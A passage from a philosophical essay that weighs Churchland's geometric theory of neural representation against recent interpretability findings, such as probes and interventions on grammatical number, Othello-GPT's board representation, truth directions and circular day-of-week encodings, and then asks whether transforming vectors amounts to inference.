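Comparing more concepts would hide the difference. Among 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of them, or 2%, involve "grandmother". If Ann and Ben agreed about nearly everything else, their overall correlation could be close to 1. This would show that their two spaces are similar overall, but not that they mean the same thing by "grandmother". Churchland would need a separate measure for each concept and a rule for deciding which of its neighbours matter. That rule would have to distinguish facts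 about grandmothers in general from facts about Ann's grandmother, which is close to the distinction Quine questioned.

Shea adds that sameness of content is still possible on Churchland's theory despite Calvo Garzón's point, since two networks with the same design, starting weights and training would have a correlation of exactly 1. But the point does make sameness very rare in practice, which is why Churchland needed similarity.

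### Clusters as the carriers of content

Shea's own proposal relies less on geometry. In his 2003 thesis, and again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007), he argued that philosophers had been unclear about which things in a network have content. Many had assumed that each unit stands for some small feature and that a whole activation vector combines these features. If so, adding a single unit changes the content of every vector.

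He thinks the vehicles are clusters, groups of points that training has brought close together. A cluster represents the property that its training samples share, that samples in other clusters lack, and that is relevant to the network's task. When a new sample lands in the cluster, the network represents that sample as having the property.

He credits clusters with content because they explain how a network handles new samples. A new echo or photograph has an input vector that the network has never received before, so a list of past inputs cannot explain a correct answer. If the new sample lands in an old cluster because it shares a property with the earlier members, that shared property helps explain the success. Failures can be explained in the same way. Shea recounts the story of a network that learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks, then failed on a new batch. The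 photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light.

A network can also misrepresent a new sample, by placing it in a cluster when it lacks the property that the training samples shared. The samples and the task set this standard, so it doesn't matter that three towns have matching distances or that Ann and Ben arrange their concepts differently. As long as Ann and Ben each have a cluster for grandmothers that was formed from grandmothers, the two clusters have the same content wherever they lie. A high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure can then be good evidence that two networks with the same training have the same contents, but a low score does not show that their contents differ.

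In this theory, the nearness of points still determines which of them belong to the same vehicle, but position no longer fixes what the vehicle means. This is a large concession for a follower of Churchland, because Churchland held that a concept's place among other concepts made up most of its meaning.

The theory also has limits, several of which Shea recognises. It explains the content of hidden layers by assuming that the network's outputs already have a meaning, which normally comes from the people who train it. For natural systems, he suggests that evolution could supply this meaning, as teleosemantics holds. A cluster can represent that the present sample is a vowel, but it has no separate parts for the sample and the property, and Shea does not claim that the theory covers concepts that people combine into thoughts. The theory also fits networks that sort their inputs better than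 it fits language models, which often represent features as overlapping directions. Shea allows that the basic vehicles may sometimes be components that combine to produce the clusters, which might be a way to extend the theory.

### Do large models converge?

The colour networks had at most ten hidden units. Much larger models have since provided a better test of whether separate systems arrive at similar geometries. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that separate models do, and that they become more alike as they become more capable. They suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical picture of the world, which produces all their data.

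Huh and colleagues compared neighbours rather than correlating all the distances. For each item, they listed the closest items in each of two models and calculated what share of the two lists was the same. Image models that could do more tasks were more alike. When they gave pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, better language models agreed more with the image models. The best scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With lists of ten neighbours from about a thousand items, chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. They left open whether to regard it as strong.

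In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate one model's text vectors into another's without giving it any pairs of vectors for the same text. The translations came close to the correct vectors, with cosines of up to 0.92, and in the best cases the system could match thousands of shuffled vectors to their counterparts. The shape of the two sets of points was enough to match them, without the labels that Laakso and Cottrell had needed. One would expect this from Churchland's comparison with an unlabelled street map.

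Later tests were less favourable to the broader hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures give higher scores to larger networks even when there is no real agreement. When they corrected for this by shuffling the items many times to see what scores would arise by chance, most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry between image and language models disappeared. The models still tended to agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement shrinks when there are millions of items to choose from instead of about a thousand. Models may agree that a picture of a dog belongs with other dogs but not about which dogs it most resembles.

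These results support a weaker theory than the one Churchland proposed in 1998. He held that a point's content depends on its position relative to all the other points that have content. If image and language models share only rough neighbourhoods, they could share at most the part of a concept's meaning that depends on its nearest neighbours. Translations between text models suggest that models of the same kind share more.

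Convergence answers the original challenge. Models with different designs and numbers of units can have similar geometries, and researchers can detect the similarity without first deciding what any dimension means. Convergence also weakens the suspicion that a matching geometry is too easy to find, since thousands of vectors are very unlikely to line up by chance.

It does much less to answer Calvo Garzón. Language models from different companies learn from largely the same books and websites, so they are more like two people who have read the same library than like Ann and Ben. Image models and language models learn from really different data, and they agree with each other much less closely, as one would expect if differences in background knowledge distort the distances. A fairer test would compare language models trained on texts with different facts about the same subjects, such as two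 sets of family histories.

Fodor and Lepore's objection about reference and truth still stands. The agreement between image and language models is some evidence that both geometries depend on a common source. The visible world is a natural candidate, although the caption writers had already sorted what they saw into human categories. Even a common source would not ensure that the models represent it correctly. Two models trained only on medical texts from before 1980 would probably both place stomach ulcers near stress and far from infections. Their geometries could match perfectly, but most ulcers that doctors then blamed on stress were caused by a bacterium, and comparing the two models would not reveal the mistake.

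## Do trained models use the geometry of their activations?

A network can have an accurate geometry without using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, researchers might find an accurate arrangement of cities in a model's activations even if no later layer responds to it. Churchland's account requires later layers to respond, because he holds that networks use their maps to think.

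### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions under which activations represent a feature. The activations must carry information about the feature, the model must use this information for its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the feature. Harding took these conditions from existing theories of representation and worked out how to test them on language models.

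Millière and Buckner illustrate the test with grammatical number. In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb has to agree with "key", although "cabinets" is nearer. A model that chooses the right verb might represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

A probe tests the first condition. Suppose activation vectors have only two entries and grammatical number lies along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The probe calculates the dot product of v and an activation vector h, and classifies the subject as plural if the result is positive and singular if it is negative. If the vector at the end of "The key to the cabinets" is h = (1, −2), the result is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the probe correctly classifies the subject as singular. In practice, researchers fit v to labelled sentences and then test the probe on new ones.

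The probe's average loss sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. If half of the subjects are plural, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each subject's number beforehand, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A high loss shows much less, since the probe may be too simple to find information that is there. A very powerful probe might compute the answer from information that the model never combines. Harding therefore recommends the simplest probes that succeed, and only kinds of probe that resemble what the model's later layers could do.

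To test use, researchers intervene on the activations, for example by the formula

h′ = h + αv

With α = 2, the vector (1, −2) becomes (2.2, −0.4), and the probe's result rises from −1 to 1. If the model now continues with "are", it was using this direction. Using α = 1 instead brings the result to 0, which erases the grammatical number without replacing it.

Everything else in the vector should stay the same. In this example it does, because the value along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to v, is 2 before and after. This is hard to guarantee in a real model. Harding imagines BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children … at us". An intervention meant to erase grammatical number might also scramble the model's analysis of which words belong together. The model would then choose badly, but this would not show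 that it had been using grammatical number.

The third condition concerns mistakes. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe gives "plural" for the activations, and moving them to the singular side makes the model write "is", then a wrong value of the state caused the mistake. If the probe gives "singular", the mistake arose elsewhere. Calling the value wrong still assumes a standard of correctness, such as the one teleosemantics offers.

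Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation, and objects to defining representation relative to a single task because this makes explanations less general. The objection is reasonable as a point about definitions, but it is still worth testing mistakes, because this can show that a state explains a model's failures as well as its successes.

### Subject and verb number in language models

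This method had an early success with grammatical number. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reported that BERT encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along directions in its activations, and that changing this encoding predictably changes the verb. The encoding starts at the subject's position and moves to the verb's by the final layer.

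Schiffman (2026, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*) tested six larger language models, with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. He looked for directions along which the activations vary a lot and that strongly affect the choice between a singular verb ("is" or "was") and a plural one ("are" or "were"). In the late layers of all six models, a single direction stood out. The score in the table is the probability that a model leans further towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that is always wrong scores 0.

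| Intervention | Score in the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only this direction | 0.91 or higher |
| Remove this direction | 0.25 or lower |
| Flip this direction | 0.10 or lower |

For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman continued the intervention while GPT-2 Medium generated a longer text, the model produced "all men is created equal". The intervention also disrupted agreement for verbs such as "has" and "have", which he had not used to find the direction.

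This is very good evidence that the models use the direction, which is necessary for correct agreement. A model without any information about number should guess and score about 0.5, but after the removal these models usually chose the wrong verb. Something else in the vector, perhaps the number of the nearer noun, may have determined their choice.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for the source of this information in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as the sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. When they removed the plural features from a noun like "men" in "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. When they added plural features to singular nouns, it produced plural verbs. Singular features had less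 effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results.

They also found that only some of the features marking plural nouns affected the verb. The others carry information about number that the model does not use for this task, although it might use them for another, such as choosing between "it" and "they". One feature seemed to mark only plural words for people, such as "children", and another affected the verb only if other words separated it from the subject.

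Schiffman's single direction is compatible with this collection of features, because he measured activations at the last word before the verb, late in the network, when the model may have already merged several earlier signals into one. But these experiments concern a property of words, so a model could pass all of them without representing anything outside the text.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to test for something beyond the text used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives the square of each new disc but not the later changes of colour.

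Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 8 layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers on such lists. It received the names of the squares in order, such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next one. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain this accuracy, for the reason Yetman gave against look-up tables.

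Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes that looked for a single direction per category were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of their own were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the probe's own computation does not explain its accuracy on the trained one.

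To test whether the network uses this geometry, they changed the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors each illegal move it included and each legal move it left out. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on 1,000 altered boards that legal play can never reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. So the network's predictions followed the altered board even when no game in its training data could have produced it.

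Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the simple probes had failed. The network classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. A simple probe can add the numbers in a vector but cannot multiply them together, so it can find m but not the colour. When they probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. They could then change a disc's owner with the formula h′ = h + αv, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

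Othello-GPT therefore carries information about the board and uses it. It is less clear that it uses a map in Churchland's sense, in which the distances between states matter. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' directions for all the squares and found that those for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in a shape somewhat like the board. But the interventions changed one square at a time, so they show that the network uses its state for a square such as C4 without showing whether it uses the nearness of that state to the one for B4.

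### One board or many local rules

A person following a game of Othello can update a few discs in their mental picture of the board after each move. Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the whole position from the list of moves each time, within eight layers, because a transformer's lower layers have no access to what its upper layers computed at earlier moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, found evidence that the network does so with many rough rules about small parts of the board. One rule is that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong if B4 already belonged to the current player, and later layers then have to correct the error. Other units respond to the number of moves played, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in a game. The report could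 not rule out that the network also uses a single compact method.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that short rules predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 hidden units in one layer's feed-forward network fairly well. A typical rule requires one square to be empty, the next to be the opponent's and the one after that to be the current player's. The researchers switched off the units for one pattern that made a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units do what the rules describe, but the small effect suggests that other mechanisms contribute to the same predictions.

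The network does not always need the full board position to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often identified the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete position. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network can rely on which squares are empty. Even then, changing its representation of the board changed its predicted moves as expected.

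*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applied a stricter standard. A model should allow the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and it should distinguish lists that lead to different positions. The version trained on random games did well on both tests, and it continued to play almost perfectly when researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The version trained on championship games failed immediately. Li and colleagues' probes had found the board in that version too, with an error rate of about 9%, so a fairly successful probe does not guarantee a coherent model.

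The local rules in Othello-GPT are compatible with its having a model of the board, though some people conclude from them that it has none. Many of the rules describe how the network computes the position, and many rough rules can combine to produce an accurate representation of the board. The rules are evidence against the idea that the network uses one complete representation for every move.

The result only partly supports Churchland's account. The network learned without explicit instructions, as he would expect, and it works even though its rules are sometimes wrong. But a unit that responds when one square is empty and the next holds an opponent's piece behaves much more like a rule with an "and" in it than like a prototype.

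*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and supported the original claim. Models of ordinary text are harder to test because there is no complete record of the situation to compare them with. The 2024 evaluation used logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 gave the right answer whenever the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.56 out of 1 on distinguishing situations that allow different further clues. This is evidence that a model can solve such puzzles without a coherent picture of them. It is weaker evidence of how current models solve them, because GPT-4 is now an old model.

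### Truth and the word "not"

Some researchers have tried to tell from a model's activations whether it treats a sentence as true. They trained probes on true sentences such as "Paris is in France" and false ones such as "Paris is in Spain", and the probes did well on similar sentences. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried such probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not in Spain". The probes failed, which shows that they had not learned to detect truth in general.

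In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation after finding two relevant directions in several language models. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but is reversed in negated sentences. The table shows an invented example where the probe learned the weights 1 and 2 from plain sentences alone.

| Sentence | Value on first direction | Value on second direction | Probe's result |
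|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Plain and false | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Negated and true | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Negated and false | −1 | 2 | 3 |

A positive result means "true", so the probe gets every plain sentence right and every negated one wrong. A probe trained on both kinds can learn the weights 1 and 0, which classify all four correctly. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this finding reached 94% accuracy on simple factual statements, so the earlier probes' failure did not show that the models lacked the information.

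Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes its own four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means, for instance, that a sentence and its negation should not both come out as true, and the earlier probes failed this condition. Uniformity means that the same representation should work across subjects.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark moved activations along a truth direction and made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the models use that direction. A direction that meets all four conditions might still track common opinion rather than truth. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test statements that most people are wrong about.

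### Regions, directions and curves

Churchland expected concepts to be regions with the best examples in the middle, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders mostly find directions. Suppose a layer represents temperature on a line, with cold at −1, warm at 0 and hot at 1. Warm is easy to identify by looking for the nearest prototype, but a single threshold can't isolate it, because any cut-off leaves cold or hot on the same side as warm.

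Bending the line into a curve solves the problem. If the layer adds a second number, the square of the first, the three points become (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A threshold of 0.5 on the second number separates warm from both cold and hot. A curve therefore lets later layers pick out middle values using only weighted sums and thresholds.

The advantage of directions is that they allow superposition. In a layer with only two units, three features can have the directions

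a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature. If the first two are present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the reading is weaker but still correct. If all three are present, they cancel out and the vector is (0, 0). The arrangement works only as long as few features are present at once.

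This is why sparse autoencoders have many more features than the model has units but use only a few at a time. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe one that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million features, including one for passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

These tools can only find the kinds of structure they are designed to detect. A sparse autoencoder describes every vector as a sum of directions, so it would describe even a curve or a round region that way, perhaps with separate features for different parts. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that people still have to judge whether the features are really the model's own. Published work therefore reports many directions partly because of the method, although interventions confirm some of them.

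Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with each day about 51.4° from the next. To find the day two days after Saturday, a model can turn Saturday's vector by about 102.9°, past Sunday to Monday. Engels and colleagues showed by intervention that two models use these circles to answer such questions.

Schiffman studied a purer case, small transformers trained to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours, where 50 + 5 = 2. At first they only memorised the sums in their training data. When they began to get new sums right, "add 1" had become a rotation in a small part of their activation space. Removing this part reduced accuracy to about chance. Separately trained networks used different rotations, and each used several at once, although one would have been enough.

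In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, writes text with lines of limited width. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position on a curve in activation space. Attention heads detect when the line is nearly full by comparing this curve with a similar one for the line's width, in effect rotating one to match the other.

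The curves fit Churchland's account better than anything else in this research. Neighbouring states represent neighbouring days or lengths, and the model gets its answer by moving through the space. Churchland had similarly described a cat's gallop as a closed loop. With these curves, the model also uses relations between its states, not just a single direction.

Grammatical number fits Churchland's account less well. The further a vector lies towards the plural end of Schiffman's direction, the more strongly the model prefers a plural verb, and Churchland would expect this gradation. But nothing suggests that there is a most typical plural in the middle of a region, and if the singular is only the absence of a plural mark, there is at most one prototype.

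Transformers rescale vectors to a standard size before most steps, so only a vector's overall direction then matters. A defender of prototype regions might point out that all the vectors within, say, 30° of the "dog" direction now form a round patch with a centre, but this helps only for vectors that represent little else. A vector that represents a dog, a plural and a French word equally strongly, in three directions at right angles, is about 55° from the "dog" direction. It is well outside the patch, yet it represents a dog just as clearly.

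### Several kinds of vehicle

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should not expect a single answer to how a network represents things. Natural languages contain names, sentences and signs of whether a speaker is asking or asserting, and these work in different ways. A network may likewise have several kinds of vehicle and format, and what its weights store may differ from what its activation vectors carry.

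Some representations are only labels. In Pythia's vocabulary, for example, "The" is number 510 and "man" is number 637, and the difference of 127 means nothing. Other representations mirror the structure of what they represent, as when similar colours have similar vectors. Like Williams, Mallory holds that this mirroring represents nothing unless the network has an operation that responds to the relations between the vectors.

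Attention compares tokens' vectors by calculating a dot product for each pair of tokens. An older recurrent network compresses a text into one state and has no step that compares the vectors of two words. On Mallory's view, transformers therefore represent in at least two ways, through directions and through the distances that attention makes available. This helps Churchland's account because it identifies a part of the network that works with relations in activation space.

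However, Laakso and Cottrell measured distances between raw activation vectors, while attention multiplies each vector by learned matrices before taking the dot product. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their dot product is 0. If the query matrix leaves (1, 0) unchanged and the key matrix swaps the entries of (0, 1), both results are (1, 0) and the score is 1. Attention then gives a high score to two vectors that an outside observer would call unrelated. Each attention head has its own matrices, so a network can use many geometries of the same activation vectors at once. Two models could match in their raw distances and still differ in which relations they use.

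### Do distinct parts carry distinct contents?

Interventions on a single direction suggest that a network has separate parts for separate contents. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, argues against a similar assumption about brains. The view he rejects, which he attributes to Shea's later work among others, is that each content in a process has its own physical part of the brain, and that the causal links between these parts match the steps of an algorithm.

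Burnston's account, which is very close to Churchland's, rests mainly on evidence that many nerve cells, especially in the front of the brain, respond to several features of a task at once. Neuroscientists therefore treat the activity of all the recorded cells as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and use statistical methods to find a few directions that account for most of the variation. Burnston thinks the path of the whole population through this space explains the animal's behaviour. He still thinks that brains contain real representations, and proposes to tell them apart by how different features of the task affect the path.

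Single units in artificial networks are often just as mixed. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an image classifier with one unit that responded strongly to both lipsticks and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. No one could sensibly say what such a unit represents by itself. Othello-GPT is a partial exception, since nearly half of the units in one layer follow fairly simple rules.

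A network can keep contents separate even when they share the same units. Schiffman could flip grammatical number while the text stayed otherwise readable, and the small transformer that learned to follow variables kept names and values in largely separate directions. Burnston could accept this, because his own method also finds directions in the activity of a whole population. He denies that each content has its own physical part.

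His doubts about matching causal links to the steps of an algorithm get less support from a second task that Schiffman studied. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", which requires detecting that John's name occurs twice. Altering the relevant part of the activations at the last word reversed the answer in all six models, but deleting that part had little effect. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman also deleted the relevant part at the second "John", so the information was in more than one place.

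Yet Schiffman could predict the state at the last word from the state at the second "John" with a single fitted table of weights. When he changed the state at "John", the table predicted between 61% and 87% of the resulting change at the last word. This looks like a two-step procedure, in which the model registers the repeated name and then uses it to choose the other one. Each step occupies a space of several dimensions spread over many units, so the model has something like the stages that Burnston doubts, but they are not separate physical parts.

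## Is transforming vectors enough for reasoning?

A language model that reads "Curiosity killed the" will usually continue with "cat". Millière and Buckner use this as an example of a step that could be mere habit, a pairing of one input with one output learned in training. If a user instead writes "If the wug is dax, then the blick is fep. The wug is dax," it follows that the blick is fep. The model cannot have learned to connect these words in training, because they are invented. The step has the form of modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q", whatever P and Q are about.

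A network produces both continuations by transforming vectors, so either both are reasoning or only some transformations count as reasoning. Philosophers have proposed several standards for telling inferences from other mental steps, and Churchland's account does much better on some than on others.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Under his "Taking Condition", the most demanding of the standards, this is an inference only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason.

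The condition excludes steps in which one thought causes another merely because of its content. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a gloomy person who thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world" whenever he notices that he is having fun. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he does not treat his fun as evidence of suffering. Someone who infers has a reason for the conclusion. Other people can judge whether the reason is good and hold the person responsible for reasoning badly.

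Boghossian rules out "machine inferences" on this ground, because people hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible, not the machine. He also rules out animals and the unconscious processing behind vision. Churchland wanted a single account to cover all of these, so by this standard his account counts far too many processes as inference. But the disagreement is limited, because Boghossian is defining the kind of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge, and he allows that steps which depend on content may explain what we call inference in animals and machines. He also does not say what the state of taking is made of. It could be a pattern of brain activity, although Churchland's model of inference as vector completion does not include such a state.

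The condition faces an old puzzle. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, the thinker seems to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, which would require another such belief, and so on without end. Boghossian answers that general states can guide behaviour directly. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left does not have to work out that a particular ball is such a case. Churchland could use this example, since a trained network also responds to a new case without consulting a rule.

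In quick, everyday inferences people do not notice themselves taking the premises to support the conclusion, but Boghossian holds that they do so tacitly. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge people gain by inference, and that we do not need it to understand what inference is. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, looks for a middle way, in which a feeling that the conclusion follows replaces the belief that it does. Language models assign probabilities to their answers, but being confident of an answer is different from sensing that it follows from the premises. The gloomy man, for example, may be quite sure that there is suffering in the world without sensing that this follows.

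### Steps that respond to structure

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum drop the Taking Condition and ask what distinguishes inference psychologically. They define a "bare inferential transition" as a step between two states with sentence-like structure. The step must occur only because a rule built into the system leads from the structure of the first state to the structure of the second. For example, a mind might be built to move from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and from any other thought of that form to the matching conclusion.

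Such steps can be fast and unconscious. In an experiment they cite, people read a sentence of the form "If P then Q" for 2.5 seconds. P then appeared for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that people were not aware of it. This made Q easier to process. Showing Q in the same way did not make P easier to process, although a simple association from reading the two together should have worked in both directions.

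Inferences and associations also change in different ways. Someone who learns that bananas are red, and that pranksters have been painting them yellow, will stop inferring that a fruit is yellow because it is a banana. An association between bananas and yellow would survive this discovery, and would weaken only if the person kept seeing bananas that weren't yellow and yellow things that weren't bananas.

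Churchland's doctor, whose measles prototype is activated by a rash and a fever, partly passes this test. If the doctor hears that the rash appeared after a change of washing powder, this may move the activation vector out of the measles region, and the doctor will then stop expecting a cough. So prototypes can respond to evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still not call the diagnosis a bare inferential transition unless the doctor's states had sentence-like parts. A prototype seems less like a sentence, which divides correctly into words in only one way, than like a photograph, any piece of which still shows part of the scene.

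Some vectors do have such parts, as the tags that tie names to countries showed. The definition also allows the structured states to be vectors and the built-in rule to consist of trained weights. The standard therefore counts only against the strongest reading of Churchland, on which there are no sentence-like parts.

It is difficult to tell whether a rule is built into a network, because a system can have a built-in rule and rarely follow it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a departure from the rule as a performance error if another system interrupted the process or if something went wrong at a lower level, as with a blow to the head. Nobody has established where one system ends and another begins in a language model.

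### Steps that work for any content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, asks whether the way a system gets from input to output depends on what the input is about. A basic network that labels photographs has learned to map one region of its input space to "train" and another to "cherry". Knowing how it maps trains doesn't help to work out how it should map cherries. Shea calls this content-specific computation. In modus ponens, by contrast, a single procedure gets from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", whatever P and Q are about.

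Shea argues that a basic network is content-specific even though it applies the same formula, f(Wx + b), to every input. All networks follow common principles in how their units add up signals, just as all computers follow the laws of physics. Content-specificity concerns the patterns of activity that represent trains and cherries, and at that level a basic network treats each region separately. As a result, changing the weights for one region can spoil the results in another, so the network tends to forget old tasks when it learns new ones.

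Churchland's sonar network is content-specific in this sense. But vectors can support the other kind of computation too, and attention shows how. Suppose that a text contains two conditionals, "if P then Q" and "if R then S", and that an attention head stores each first clause as a key and each second clause as a value. Let the key for P be (1, 0) and the key for R be (0, 1), and let the values be

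Q = (3, 7), S = (−2, 4)

When P then appears in the text, the head's query is (5, 0). Its dot products with the keys are 5 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.993 and 0.007. The output is about (2.97, 6.98), which is very close to Q. If Q had been (−5, 1), the same weights would have produced about (−4.98, 1.02). The head retrieves whatever the text has paired with P, even when Q is new.

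This invented head is simpler than anything in a real model, but it shows that a vector transformation can apply a general procedure. It even does so by measuring the similarity between the query and the keys. Shea describes networks with a separate memory that also use similarity. They store each situation they encounter and evaluate a new one by the stored cases most like it. Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation. If so, Churchland described one half of human thinking well, and his geometrical vocabulary can be extended to the other half, though his own examples rarely needed this.

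### Reasoning by similarity

Cameron Buckner proposed a much less demanding standard for reasoning in 2019, mainly so that it could include animals. On his view, an animal can reason about what to do by judging which kind of situation it is in. According to Millière and Buckner, the animal's mental states do not need sentence-like structure, and it can rely on rules of thumb suited to its surroundings instead of logic. A memorised response, however, does not count as reasoning.

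Boghossian illustrates the difference with two animals taken from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A frog only reacts, so after swallowing a piece of birdshot rolled in front of it, it will swallow the next piece too. A nesting piping plover combines what it sees with what it remembers. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless.

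This standard suits Churchland's account best. Recognising the harmless visitor means placing it in the right region of a space shaped by experience. The crab, whose map is fixed, fails the test, as does the frog. But the standard may be too weak to separate reasoning from other skilled processing, since the network that forecasts the weather would probably meet it. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) suggests that we should not expect a sharp boundary, because steps between states form a continuum from mere causation to conscious inference in language. That is plausible, but it means that "reasoning just is the transformation of vectors" cannot be right as it stands, since vector transformations occur all along the continuum.

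### Logic and belief in people and models

If models applied logical rules as a calculator applies arithmetic, the subject of an argument should not affect how they judge it. Psychologists have known for decades that it affects how people do. In one classic study, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and several language models the same newly written problems. The models, all now old, were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. In the easiest task, a problem might begin "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offer two endings, "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models usually chose the answer that followed from the premise, and whether that answer was absurd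 had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether syllogisms, short arguments with two premises, were valid. For example, one might argue that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. This sounds fine but is invalid, because the people who write essays might not include any students. People and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, mainly because they tended to accept any argument with a believable conclusion.

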